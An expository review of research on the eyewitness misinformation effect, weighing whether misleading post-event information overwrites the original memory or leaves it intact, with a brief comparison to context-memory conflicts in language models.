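# Post-event misinformation: is the original memory overwritten, or do both versions survive?

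## The misinformation experiment and the question it raises

The misinformation effect is a drop in the accuracy of people's reports of an event they witnessed, after they encounter false information about it. For example, someone watches a car stop at a stop sign, then reads a question that mentions a yield sign, and later reports having seen a yield sign. Psychologists have produced the effect in laboratories since the 1970s, and few doubt that it is real, but they disagree about what happens to the memory of the stop sign. The false detail may have erased it. Memory may still hold both signs, with the yield sign coming to mind more easily, or the witness may remember both but no longer know which one was at the roadside. The witness may also never have taken in the stop sign, in which case there was no memory of it to damage.

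The answer matters to interviewers, who have reason to keep looking for a cue that will bring back the original memory only if they think it is intact. Ayers and Reder (1998), in *A theoretical review of the misinformation effect*, add a legal concern, that jurors tend to find eyewitness testimony among the most compelling kinds of evidence.

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus started the modern line of research. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes one of her first studies, which she ran with an undergraduate, John Palmer, and published in 1974. People watched films of car accidents and then estimated the speed of the cars. Those who read that the cars "smashed into" each other gave higher estimates than those who read that they "hit" each other. A week later, the "smashed into" group was also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the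 film showed none. The name "misinformation effect" took hold only in the late 1980s, after a decade of experiments on the effect.

### An event, a false detail and a test

Nearly all of these experiments have three stages. People first see an event, usually on film or in slides. They then receive more information about it, which for some of them includes one false detail. Finally, they take a memory test on what they saw. The detail they saw is the *original item*, and the false detail is the *misleading item*.

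The best-known misinformation experiment is the first in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978). In it, 195 students at the University of Washington viewed 30 colour slides for about three seconds each. The slides showed a red Datsun driving along a side street to an intersection, turning right and knocking down a pedestrian on the crosswalk. About half of the students saw the Datsun at a stop sign. The rest saw the same scene with a yield sign.

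Immediately after the slides, the students answered 20 questions. Question 17 was whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign"; a second version had "yield sign" instead. The question is about the passing car and presupposes that the sign was there. It named the sign they had seen for 95 students and the wrong sign for the other 100.

The students next spent 20 minutes on an unrelated short story. Two projectors then showed 15 pairs of slides side by side, and the students picked the slide in each pair that they had seen before. In the critical pair, one slide showed the Datsun at the stop sign and the other showed it at the yield sign. A test that asks people to choose between the original item and the misleading item is called the *standard test*.

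Of the students whose question had named the correct sign, 75% chose the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong sign. If the second group had simply forgotten the sign, they would have guessed, and about half would have been right. Their score was lower than that, so the false question drew some of them towards the wrong slide. The evidence for this effect is modest, because the shortfall from 50% is significant only on a one-tailed test, but the gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

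The side-by-side format came out of a failed pilot in which 129 people saw the two critical slides at different points in a longer series and answered yes or no to each. People who had read about the wrong sign said yes 71% of the time to the slide they had seen and 70% of the time to the one they had not, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. But most people said yes to whichever slide came up first, and the slides looked so alike that some viewers may have taken the second for a repeat of the first. Making people choose between the two removed that problem.

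The group that scored 75% had read about the correct sign, which amounts to a reminder. The 34-point gap between that group and the one that scored 41% therefore combines the help from a true detail with the harm from a false one. To measure the harm alone, an experimenter has to compare a *misled* condition, in which people receive a false detail, with a *control* condition, which is the same except that people are told nothing false about that detail. Strictly speaking, the misinformation effect is the difference between these two conditions.

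Loftus and colleagues made that comparison in their fifth experiment, in which 80 people saw new slides of a car backing into a man in a parking lot. Four slides each contained a detail that came in two versions. For example, some people saw a pair of skis leaning against a tree, and others saw a shovel. After a ten-minute filler task, people read a three-paragraph account of the slides, supposedly written by someone who had looked at them for much longer. The account named the wrong object for some of the four details and no object for the others, which served as controls. On the standard test ten minutes later, people were right about 70.8% of the control details and 55.3% of the misled ones.

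That result is cleaner but smaller, at about 15 points. The figure for misled participants is also back above 50%. The explanation in the 1978 paper is that shovels vary in appearance, while stop signs look alike. Someone who has only read about a shovel imagines one, and if it doesn't match the shovel on the test slide, the person can reject that slide without remembering any skis. This seems plausible, though it is hard to be sure with four pairs of slides. It does mean that the size of the effect depends on the materials as well as on memory.

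### The size of the effect

The result has held up. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, repeated one of the 1978 experiments online. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and, in a second session, read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Those who read about the wrong traffic sign reported the correct one less often than controls.

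The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* covers 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025 that used the three-stage design. They included 59,079 participants and yielded 1,998 separate measurements of the effect. The average was g = 0.735, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.663 to 0.808.

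The statistic g puts experiments with different tests on one scale. It is the average control score minus the average misled score, divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average), with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0 would mean that the false information made no difference. A g of 0.735 means that the misled average is about three quarters of a standard deviation below the control average. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 77 out of 100 control participants would score higher than the average misled participant. This is a big effect by the standards of experimental psychology.

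But the effect varied widely around this average. The meta-analysis reports an I² of 92%, which means that about nine tenths of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise. The variance of the effects was 0.697, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.83, larger than the average effect itself. Taken at face value, and again assuming a bell curve, these numbers imply that the true effect is zero or reversed in nearly one case in five. Some of the variation has known sources. The effect was larger where control participants remembered more, which makes sense, since a false detail can do little to a memory that hardly anyone has. It was smaller where experimenters warned people after the false information. The meta-analysis suggests that the misinformation effect may be several related phenomena, involving both memory and how people decide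 what to answer. If so, a single explanation is unlikely to cover all 480 studies.

### Four accounts of the original memory

What, then, happened to the original? Four answers have dominated the debate.

*Replacement*, also called overwriting, is the view that the false detail destroys or alters the stored original. The *no-harm* view is that the false detail does not change the original memory. People pick the misleading item because they didn't remember the original anyway, or because they set aside what they remember in favor of what they read or what they think the experimenter wants. *Retrieval competition* is the view that memory holds both details, but the false one is recalled instead of the original or blocks access to it. *Source confusion* is the view that people remember a detail but misjudge where it came from, thinking they saw something they only read.

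Two broader terms apply to several of these accounts. *Coexistence* is the general claim that memory stores both the original and the false detail; retrieval competition is one form of it. *Memory impairment* is any reduced ability to remember the original, whether the memory is gone from storage or only hard to retrieve. Replacement and retrieval competition both involve impairment, while under the no-harm view there is none. Source confusion does not require it, since a person can remember both signs and still be wrong about which one was in the slides. Ayers and Reder use "misinformation effect" for the difference in scores, whatever its cause, and "memory impairment" for the part of that difference that comes from memory. Many arguments in this field are about whether the difference in scores is evidence of memory impairment.

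A lower score on the standard test is poor evidence that the original memory was overwritten. Suppose 100 people in a control condition score 70%, about what the skis-and-shovel experiment found. If everyone who does not remember the detail guesses, then 40 people remember it and 60 guess, 30 of them correctly. Now suppose another 100 people like them are given a false detail, and their score falls to 55%.

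Replacement can explain the fall if the false detail overwrites the original in 15 of the 40 people who had it, and those 15 now choose the misleading item. Retrieval competition gives the same total if the 15 still have the original in memory but the false detail comes to mind instead. Source confusion also gives that total if the 15 remember both details but think the false one was in the slides. The no-harm view can explain the 55% with all 40 still remembering the original and choosing correctly. Suppose that, of the 60 who never had the original, 30 remember the false detail from the text and choose it because it is the only one they recognise. The other 30 guess, and 15 of them guess correctly, so the total is 40 plus 15, or 55.

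So four different states of memory produce the same score and the same mistake. Running the standard test on more people would only measure the 55% more precisely.

Loftus accepted much of this. Loftus and Schooler (1985) granted that choosing the suggested item is, by itself, hard to interpret as a sign of damaged memory. People might choose it because their memory has been altered, but they might also be going along with the experimenter or have failed to take in the original. Loftus and colleagues had already acknowledged in the 1978 paper that their data could not settle whether the new information alters the old memory or competes with it. They saw that the problem went beyond their own data, because someone who believes in alteration can never prove that the original will not turn up, while someone who believes that both memories survive can always blame a failure to find it on the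 wrong cue or technique.

To get past this near-stalemate, researchers built tests on which the four accounts predict different scores. The most influential is the *modified test*, which leaves out the misleading item and has people choose between the original item and a *new item*, a third detail they haven't been shown or told about.

### The same question about language models

A language model is a program that continues text, and it can get a fact from two places. The first is its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned when training on a very large body of text adjusted the millions or billions of numbers inside it, called weights. The second is the *context*, the text available to the model when it answers, including the user's prompt and any documents a search tool has retrieved. The two usually agree or cover different things. Researchers call a contradiction between them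 a *context-memory conflict*.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, created such conflicts with false statements about capital cities. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" A model that learned "Warsaw" in training may answer "Warsaw" or "London". Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models and got both kinds of answer, in proportions that varied with the model and the wording of the question.

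As in the traffic sign experiment, an earlier fact is followed by a false statement, then by a question that can be answered from the false statement. The answer "London" alone doesn't show what happened to "Warsaw", just as choosing the yield sign doesn't show what happened to the memory of the stop sign. Some models also resemble the witness who never noticed the sign. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some of the smaller models could not name a book's author even without a false statement in the prompt, so when such a model repeats a false author, the false statement has not displaced a correct answer.

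The models are easier to study than people in one respect, because an experimenter can delete the false sentence from the prompt and ask again. The prompt changes the model's answer but not its weights, although Yu and colleagues describe it as overwriting what the model learned. The original can be literally replaced only if someone trains the model further on the false fact.

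## The case for replacement of the original memory

In November 1975, Loftus and three colleagues presented the pilot version of the traffic sign experiment at a conference in Denver. Their title, "Destruction of a visual memory by verbal information", stated the replacement view bluntly.

The published version, by Loftus and colleagues, had a milder title but described how the original memory might be replaced. The witness notices the stop sign and stores it as part of the scene. A later question mentions a yield sign, and this enters memory too. It alters the stored scene, which now has a yield sign in it, rather than remaining a separate record of something the witness read. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, called this "destructive updating".

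The 1978 paper left open the alternative that the original and false memories compete, but this comes close to destruction of the original. The false detail might create a new, stronger representation that suppresses the original until it is "for all intents and purposes, gone".

### Are memories permanent?

In the 1970s, the idea of replacement conflicted with what psychologists generally believed about memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, recalled that the prevailing textbook view treated stored memories as permanent and forgetting as a failure to retrieve them. On that view, a questionnaire could not erase someone's memory of a stop sign.

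Loftus challenged the assumption that memory is permanent in a 1979 article on the malleability of memory, and again in 1980 with the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus, in "On the permanence of stored information in the human brain". According to the test publisher PAR, 84% of the psychologists the two had surveyed and 69% of the other people shared this assumption and agreed that hypnosis or another special technique could eventually recover inaccessible details. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *Neuroscience*, mention a poll with the same 84% figure and side with the other 16%, on the common-sense ground that brains need to forget.

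The Loftuses concluded that neither the stories about hypnosis nor the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield showed that all memories survive. Even a genuine recovery proves only that one particular memory was still there. Penfield's work provided the most striking evidence for permanence. He applied a weak electric current to the brains of conscious patients during operations, and some of them seemed to relive scenes from their past. But of the roughly 1,100 patients he operated on, only 40 reported anything like a memory when he stimulated the temporal lobe. Five described a complete episode, and other evidence ruled out some of those episodes as real memories.

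There is also some reason to expect a memory system to discard outdated information. Someone who learns that a friend has moved has little use for the old address, and remembering both can lead to mistakes. Similarly, a witness who believes the questionnaire would see the yield sign as a correction and have little use for the original memory.

The argument of 1979 and 1980 shows that replacement is possible, but only experiments can show that false information actually destroys a memory. Memories might fade on their own and still not be changed by false information in a questionnaire.

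### What the traffic sign experiments add

A false detail can replace the original memory only if that memory formed in the first place. To check whether people had taken in the sign, Loftus and colleagues showed the accident slides to 90 more students and had them fill in a sketch of the scene immediately afterwards. When the sketch already included a car near the intersection, which drew attention to that corner, 60% of those who had seen the stop sign and 52% of those who had seen the yield sign added it, so at least half of the students had taken in the right sign.

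This argument for impairment does not account for forgetting. The students made their drawings at once but took the memory test more than 20 minutes later. Suppose that 56 students in 100 took in the sign, the other 44 all fell for the false one, and nobody forgot the sign before the test. The score should then be 56%. Misled students in the first experiment scored 41%, so about 15 in 100 must have had the right sign but failed to choose it. But in Experiment 2 of the same paper, students who had read nothing about a sign got 63% right after that delay. If those who had forgotten were guessing, only about 27% still remembered the sign. A misled score of 41% is therefore possible without damage to any of those memories.

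Experiment 2 was designed to identify people who were merely playing along. Ninety students saw the slides, and the questionnaire mentioned the correct sign to 30 of them, the wrong sign to 30 and no sign to the rest. On the standard test, 21 students in the correct-sign group picked the right slide, compared with 19 in the no-sign group and 13 in the wrong-sign group.

The experimenters then explained what the study was about. They told the students that the questionnaire might have mentioned either sign or neither, and asked them to mark which sign they thought they had seen and which one, if any, they had read about. A student who had knowingly picked the questionnaire's sign could now say so without embarrassment. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen wrongly, two (12%) got both answers right. Random guessing would produce this result one time in six, so those two may have been lucky.

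That is decent evidence against conscious play-acting, though from very few people. It is weaker evidence against a subtler kind of deference, in which a student reasons, "I think I saw a stop sign, but the questionnaire said yield, so it must have been a yield sign." Loftus and colleagues considered this case too, but they asked on their form which sign people *thought* they had seen, and a student who had already reasoned this way could honestly mark the yield sign. The form also can't distinguish someone who lost the memory of the stop sign from someone who never noticed it.

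A later reaction-time study, which Loftus and Hoffman describe, supports the same conclusion as Experiment 2. People watched a burglary, read false details about it and took a timed version of the standard test. Misled people who chose the misleading item gave the fastest answers, and did so with high confidence. People who are guessing, or weighing their own memory against someone else's, should be slower. But we would also expect fast, confident answers if the false detail had simply filled a gap in memory.

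### The effect of timing

Experiment 3 was much larger, with 648 students, most of whom took the memory test 20 minutes, one day, two days or a week after the slides. Half of these answered the questionnaire immediately after the slides and half just before the test. Among misled students, 46% chose the right slide when the false information came early, compared with 31.5% when it came late.

Loftus and colleagues suggested that a weaker memory is easier to alter. On this account, a fresh memory of a stop sign resists the false detail in the questionnaire, but after a week the memory has faded enough for the detail to change it. This fits the replacement view and agrees with Loftus and Hoffman's later observation that people with a virtually perfect memory of a detail notice the discrepancy and aren't misled.

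This reading is hard to sustain given the results of the control students, who had read nothing about a sign. They got up to 87% right immediately after the slides but were at chance after two days, when practically no memory of the sign was left to alter. Yet the students who read the false information late did worse the longer the delay, so the harm was greatest when there was almost nothing to replace. A simpler explanation is that students who remembered neither sign from the slides chose the one they had recently read about. The early questionnaire did less harm because after a week they had largely forgotten that too.

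The students' confidence also changed. They rated each answer from 1 (sure) to 3 (a guess), and were generally surer when they were right, averaging 1.92 against 2.18 when they were wrong. After late false information, however, students who chose wrongly were more confident than those who chose correctly. Replacement would explain this, since a person whose memory now contains a yield sign has no reason to hesitate, but so would a recent and vivid memory of reading about a yield sign.

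The timing result may also be specific to this kind of material. The 1978 paper mentions an experiment Dooling and Christiaansen published in 1977, in which false information did *more* damage when it came before the delay. Their material concerned a famous person people already knew a good deal about, whereas a traffic sign is a minor detail of a scene. Neither team could explain the difference.

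### Second choices and blended colours

The second-guess studies, which Loftus reported in 1979, were a more direct attempt to find a surviving original memory. People who had chosen the misleading item on a test had to choose again from the remaining alternatives, which included the original item. They did no better than chance, though if the original memory had survived, some trace of it should have helped them once the misleading item was removed.

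A destroyed memory would produce this result, but the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the same result would occur if the false information had harmed nobody's memory. The people who make a second choice are not a fair sample of those who saw the event, because they have already chosen wrongly once, and people who don't remember the original are the most likely to do that. In the earlier example, 100 misled people score 55% although all 40 who remember the original choose it. The 45 who choose wrongly all come from the 60 who had no memory of it, so they can only guess when given a second choice.

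In one of the studies people did much worse than that, and only 23% of their second choices were correct. Replacement does not predict this figure either, since someone with no memory of the original should do about as well as chance. McCloskey and Zaragoza attribute the result to a bias in the colours on offer, unrelated to people's memory of the original, that steered them towards a wrong answer.

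McCloskey and Zaragoza made a similar complaint about an experiment by Weinberg, Wadsworth and Baron (1983). People in that experiment saw a yellow yield sign, and some of them then read about a stop sign. In the final test they chose between a yellow yield sign and a red one, and misled people did worse than controls. McCloskey and Zaragoza thought this choice of items was unfortunate because stop signs are red, so anyone who had read about one would lean towards the red yield sign. Loftus and colleagues defended the experiment and considered the choice fortunate. They argued that a red yield sign combines the shape of the original with the colour of the false detail, so it lets people report a memory in which the two have merged.

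A memory that blends the original with the misinformation would be good evidence for alteration, and Loftus found such blends in 1977. People saw slides in which a green car drove past an accident, and some of them later read that the car was blue. They then picked the colour they remembered from a wheel of 30 strips. Misled people tended towards blue, but some chose a bluish green, which they had neither seen nor read about. If both colours were intact in memory and people reported only one, they should have picked green or blue.

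McCloskey and Zaragoza also replied that someone who remembers seeing green and reading blue might choose bluish green as a sensible compromise. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people defended their blended answers with such conviction. They conceded, however, that the two colours might be stored separately in memory and combine only when a person tries to recall the car. A blended answer therefore shows that both sources influenced the report, but not when they combined. Most misinformation experiments also use objects, and a blend of a hammer and a screwdriver is harder to imagine than a blend of green and blue.

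By this time Loftus was defending a weaker claim than that misinformation destroys the original memory. In 1985 she and her colleagues repeated that nobody can rule out a hidden original, and recommended studying what people sincerely report instead. Four years later, Loftus and Hoffman judged that in typical experiments people's acceptance of false details plays a major role, memory impairment plays some role, and pure guessing plays little or none. In the clearest case of acceptance, someone with no memory of the original detail adopts the false one as a memory of their own. Loftus and Hoffman thought this mattered whether or not a dormant original could still be revived.

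They also noted that some biologically minded psychologists thought new facts about the brain would be needed to settle whether memories are actually lost from storage.

### Reconsolidation as a possible mechanism

Neuroscientists had long known that a new memory is fragile at first and becomes stable over hours or days, a process they call consolidation. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux found in rats that an established fear memory needs new protein in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, after the animal recalls it. If a drug blocks production of this protein at that point, the animal later shows much less fear. Recall had apparently made a settled memory changeable, so the brain had to store it again. This second round of storage is called *reconsolidation*.

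If recalling a memory makes it changeable, there is a definite moment when one version could replace another, which the case for replacement had lacked. On this account, a witness recalls the stop sign and then reads about a yield sign, and the brain stores the scene again with the yield sign in it. The account also predicts that false information will distort memory more in people who have recently recalled the event.

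There was good reason to expect the opposite, because recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it (the testing effect), and a stronger memory should resist false information better. The question also matters in practice, because witnesses usually describe what they saw to an emergency operator or a police officer before they hear anyone else's version. The standard laboratory procedure leaves this step out.

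In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (2009), Chan, Thomas and Bulevich showed 36 students about 40 minutes of the television series *24*. Half of the students then answered questions about 24 details, such as what the terrorist used to knock out the flight attendant, while the others played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, they all heard a spoken summary of the episode. It repeated eight of the details correctly, left out eight and changed eight, for example by replacing the terrorist's hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag. Finally, everyone answered the 24 questions.

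Students who had recalled the episode beforehand gave the false version about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. The difference was about the same in a second experiment with 60 adults whose average age was over 70. Later researchers named this *retrieval-enhanced suggestibility*.

But the result alone does not show that the false version replaced the true one. Earlier research on word lists had found that being tested on one set of material helps people learn the next set. The early questions may only have helped the students learn the chloroform rag.

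To separate the two explanations, Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 students and a different final test. The students reported everything they could remember in answer to each question, whatever its source and whether or not they thought it was correct, so they could report both the syringe and the rag. If early recall had made the original memory vulnerable, students who had taken the first test should report fewer true details. If it had only helped them learn the summary, they should report more false details and just as many true ones.

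The students who took the early test reported far more false details than the Tetris players, a difference of 21 points. The two groups recalled the true version of the details that the summary had changed about equally often (54% and 52%). Chan and colleagues pointed out that this is not clear evidence against reconsolidation, because the early test raised correct recall by 13 points for details that the summary had left out. The test should therefore have helped with the changed details too, but that advantage had almost vanished. Students who took it recalled the true version 9 points less often for changed details than for omitted ones, while the Tetris players showed no significant loss.

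The 9-point difference is the study's best evidence for reconsolidation, but Chan and colleagues called it tentative. A well-learned false memory of the chloroform rag might still keep people from recalling the syringe, even when they are free to report both. Chan and colleagues noted that the false version did not seem to block recall among the Tetris players, but those students had learned it less well, so the comparison can't settle the point. The timing is also a problem. A memory has to consolidate before it can reconsolidate, and the false summary came about 25 minutes after the first test. Chan and colleagues had to rely on research suggesting that consolidation can happen within minutes.

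### Replies to the reconsolidation account

Chan and LaPaglia argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2013 that taking a test on a witnessed event makes the memory unstable, and that false information can then impair it. They measured the impairment with true-or-false statements that never mentioned the false detail, so participants could not score badly just by choosing it.

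Rindal, DeFranco and colleagues, including Zaragoza, disputed that conclusion in *Does Reactivating a Witnessed Memory Increase Its Susceptibility to Impairment* (2016). With new materials, they first confirmed that early recall made people report more false details. They then measured memory for the original with the modified test, which leaves out the misleading item. In two experiments, they found no sign that early recall had made the original more open to damage. When they switched to the true-or-false test that Chan and LaPaglia had used, they replicated the pair's result.

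The apparent damage depended on the test, and Rindal and colleagues argued that the true-or-false version does not allow clear conclusions about impairment. Someone who confidently remembers a chloroform rag will call a statement about a syringe false because it contradicts that memory. They may do this even if a choice between the syringe and a wooden club would have brought out some memory of the syringe. The modified test, which offers that choice, avoids the problem, though critics think it can miss small impairments.

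Gordon and Thomas (2013), in *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm*, examined how early recall affects the way people read the false information. They used the same episode of *24* with a written summary, and compared three groups. One took the final test in advance, one took an early test on related details, and one took no early test. The related questions resembled the critical ones but had different answers. For example, people had to recall on the early test how many joints a character found in her daughter's bedroom, and only on the final test where in the room she found them.

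In the first experiment, with 89 students, those who had taken no early test gave the false version of changed details 19% of the time, compared with 37% after the identical test and 32% after the related one. The result for the related test is hard to reconcile with the explanation that people must recall a particular detail before the summary can overwrite it, because that test never asked for the critical details. Correct answers fit the explanation better. They fell from 65% without an early test to 50% after the identical test, and hardly changed after the related one.

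Gordon and Thomas next showed the summary one sentence at a time and recorded how long people spent on each. Students who had taken the identical test spent an average of 5.0 seconds on sentences containing a false detail and 3.9 seconds on neutral ones. Students who had taken no early test spent 4.0 and 3.7 seconds. The early questions had apparently drawn attention to the points where the summary departed from the film, and people who spend longer on a false detail are more likely to learn it.

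In Gordon and Thomas's last experiment, 121 students could give two answers to each question, one from the film and one from the summary. Students who had taken the identical test earlier gave both versions of a changed detail 38% of the time, compared with 13% for those who had taken no early test. They gave the film's version alone less often because they so often gave the summary's version with it. When Gordon and Thomas counted the film's version whether it was given alone or with the summary's, they found no loss of access to the original.

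If a person reports both the syringe and the rag, the rag cannot have replaced the syringe in memory. Replacement might still explain the details for which people could give only the summary's version. But if recalling a memory allows it to be overwritten, an early test should have made such answers more common, and Gordon and Thomas found that it had no effect on how often people gave them.

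## The case that the original memory is unharmed

In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985), McCloskey and Zaragoza defended the no-harm view. They accepted that a false detail changes what people report, but argued that no experiment had yet shown that it changes what people remember of the event. If they are right, the retrieval competition and replacement accounts are both mistaken.

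The case that the original memory is unharmed rests on an argument and a new test. The argument is that the standard test would produce the usual results even if every original memory were intact.

### How intact memories can produce a lower score

The earlier example of 100 people illustrates the core of their argument. Suppose the original item is a hammer and the narrative mentions a screwdriver. Controls score 70% because 40 of them remember the hammer and half of the other 60 guess correctly. In the misled group, 40 people also remember the hammer, but 30 of the other 60 choose the screwdriver because they read about it. Half of the remaining 30 guess correctly, so the score falls to 55%.

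Some of the 40 who remember the hammer may also remember reading about a screwdriver and decide that the experimenter's narrative is more reliable than their own memory. If ten of them therefore choose the screwdriver, the score falls further, to 45%.

| Out of 100 people | Control | Misled, gaps filled | Misled, some also defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the hammer and choose it | 40 | 40 | 30 |
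| Remember the hammer but trust the narrative | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Don't remember the hammer, choose the narrative's screwdriver | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Guess correctly | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Guess wrongly | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| **Score** | **70%** | **55%** | **45%** |

In every column, 40 people remember the hammer.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *m* be the share of people who remember the original, *s* the share of the others who choose the misleading item because they read about it, and *d* the share of those with a memory of the original who defer to the narrative. Then:

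- control score = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2
- misled score = *m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)/2
- gap between them = *md* + (1 − *m*)*s*/2

With *m* = 0.4, *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.25, the formula gives a gap of 25 points, 10 from deference and 15 from filled gaps in memory, without any term for damage to memory.

Wiechert and colleagues concluded from their online experiments that demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the experimenter wants, produce part, but not all, of the misinformation effect.

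The formula also implies that filled gaps contribute less as more people remember the original. If filled gaps explained the whole effect, a false detail should make the least difference where memory is best, but the meta-analysis of fifty years of research found a larger effect where control participants remembered more. Comparisons between studies with different materials are weak evidence, but this one suggests that people who took in the original also contribute to the effect, whether they defer to the misinformation or lose the original memory.

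### The modified test

To find out whether misinformation impairs the original memory, McCloskey and Zaragoza needed a test that would not be affected by people filling gaps in their memory with the misleading item or deferring to the account that contained it. They therefore left the misleading item out of the answer choices. A person who saw a hammer and read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench.

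Someone who remembers the hammer will choose it, even if they trust the narrative more than their own memory, because the screwdriver is not one of the options. Someone who remembers only the screwdriver has to guess, like a control participant who doesn't remember the tool. So if the false detail has not affected memory for the hammer, both groups should score the same, 70% in the example. If it has erased the hammer from some people's memory, or made it harder to recall, those people will also have to guess, and the misled group should do worse.

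Participants saw slides of a maintenance man who comes into an office to repair a chair and steals $20 and a calculator. The critical details were his tool, a soft-drink can, a magazine and a jar of instant coffee. The narrative that followed either named the wrong object or used a neutral word such as "tool".

McCloskey and Zaragoza also rotated the objects, so that some people saw a hammer in the slides, some a wrench and some a screwdriver. They rotated the false information too, so a detail on which one person was misled was a control detail for someone else. If a hammer seems a likelier tool for a repairman than a wrench, people who are guessing will favour it, and without rotation an experimenter could mistake their preference for memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza had criticised the experiment with the yellow and red yield signs for this kind of imbalance.

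They ran six experiments and used both tests. On the standard test, misled participants got 37% right and controls 72%, so the slides and narrative did produce a misinformation effect. On the modified test, the gap was only three points, with misled participants at 72% and controls at 75%. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) lists the six modified-test results separately. Controls did better in four experiments, by five to seven points, and worse in the other two, by two and four points. None of the differences was statistically significant.

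These results are strong evidence against the idea that false information routinely destroys the original memory. A control score of 72% means that about 44 people in 100 remembered the detail and the rest guessed. If impairment alone had lowered the misled score to 37%, with everyone who lost the memory choosing the misleading item and everyone who never had it guessing as before, only about nine in 100 could still have remembered the original. The misled group should then have scored about 55% on the modified test, but it scored 72%.

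The results are still consistent with a smaller amount of damage. Filled gaps alone cannot produce a score of 37%, because even if all 56 people in 100 without a memory had chosen the misleading item, the other 44 would have been right. At least seven of those 44 must therefore have chosen wrongly. McCloskey and Zaragoza could say that those seven deferred to the narrative. If they had lost the memory instead, half of them would guess correctly on the modified test, so the scores would differ by only three or four points, which is consistent with the three-point difference McCloskey and Zaragoza found.

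### Is the modified test sensitive enough?

The main argument in Loftus and colleagues' 1985 reply was that a test with two alternatives can hide memory loss, because half of the people who have lost the memory will still guess correctly. If 40 people in 100 remember the hammer and eight of them lose that memory because of the false detail, the score falls only from 70% to 66%, which is usually too small a difference to detect in an ordinary experiment.

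They thought a better test would be a "betting form", on which people spread 100 points over four alternatives according to how likely each one seems. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and give ten each to a wrench, a screwdriver and a crowbar, while someone with no idea would give 25 to each. This separates confident answers from lucky ones. William Benzing, a student at the University of Washington, repeated McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure with betting forms for his 1985 honours thesis, and misled participants did worse than controls on both the modified and standard versions.

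This support is thin because it comes from a single undergraduate thesis whose result also helped the other side. The effect was much smaller on the modified version. Loftus and colleagues accepted that a substantial part of the ordinary misinformation effect may come from people who never took in the original and are biased towards the item they read about.

Loftus and colleagues also complained that the test offers people only whole objects. If the false detail has given someone's memory of the hammer a few features of a screwdriver, neither the hammer nor the wrench will match it exactly. The hammer will still match better, so the person will choose it and appear to have an undamaged memory. This could happen, but Loftus and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether objects blend in memory as colours do.

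A correct choice may also have been difficult to make. Donders, Schooler and Loftus reported in 1987 that misled and control participants were equally accurate on the modified test but differed widely in how quickly they answered.

### Asking about each item separately

A person can choose correctly between a hammer and a wrench either by recognising the hammer or by being sure that there was no wrench. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, suspected that many misled participants had passed the modified test in the second way, and that the forced choice was hiding the damage to their memory of the original. So they asked about each item separately.

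The experiment used McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides but only two of their test objects, the soft-drink can and the magazine, because the coffee jar's label was illegible and the man's hand covered the tool. Seventy-two Stanford undergraduates saw each slide for five seconds, read the narrative after a seven-minute filler task, and took the test after a second one. The narrative gave each student a false brand for one object and a neutral description of the other. The test had 32 true-or-false statements about the slides, including three about the can and three about the magazine. A student who had seen a Coke and read about a 7-Up therefore had to say separately whether there had been a Coke, a 7-Up and a Sunkist.

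In the control condition, 65% of students recognised the original brand, compared with only 43% in the misled condition. Misled students accepted the false brand 62% of the time, more often than the one they had seen. Both groups correctly rejected the new brand 76% of the time. Tversky and Tuchin concluded that misled people may not know which detail they saw but can still recognise that a detail is new, and that this was why McCloskey and Zaragoza had found no difference.

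Their own figures cast some doubt on that explanation. Suppose the students had been forced to choose between the original and a new brand, and had picked the one they accepted or guessed if they had given both the same answer. Controls would then have scored about 70% and misled students about 60%. That ten-point gap is larger than the three-point gap McCloskey and Zaragoza found, so the ability to reject new brands doesn't account for the near-equal scores on the modified test. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments had different participants and shared only two of the four objects. Still, it suggests that some people who say there was no Coke would pick the Coke if the only other choice were a Sunkist.

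McCloskey and Zaragoza suggested that misled participants might deny seeing the Coke even if the misinformation had not damaged their memory. Someone who never noticed the can in the slides reads about a 7-Up and believes that was the brand. When asked about a Coke, this person says no because they assume there was only one can. In the control condition, the same person would have guessed, and would sometimes have said yes. Rindal and colleagues later raised a similar objection to the true-or-false statements in Chan and LaPaglia's work on reconsolidation.

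Tversky and Tuchin replied that a second can or magazine was plausible because the office was cluttered. They also doubted that many people would reason this way during a long true-or-false test. And if some people reject the Coke because they remember only the 7-Up, others should reject the 7-Up because they remember only the Coke, so the reasoning should reduce the number of people who accept both without favouring either brand. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because the students had read about the 7-Up more recently than they had seen the Coke, and more of them may have remembered it.

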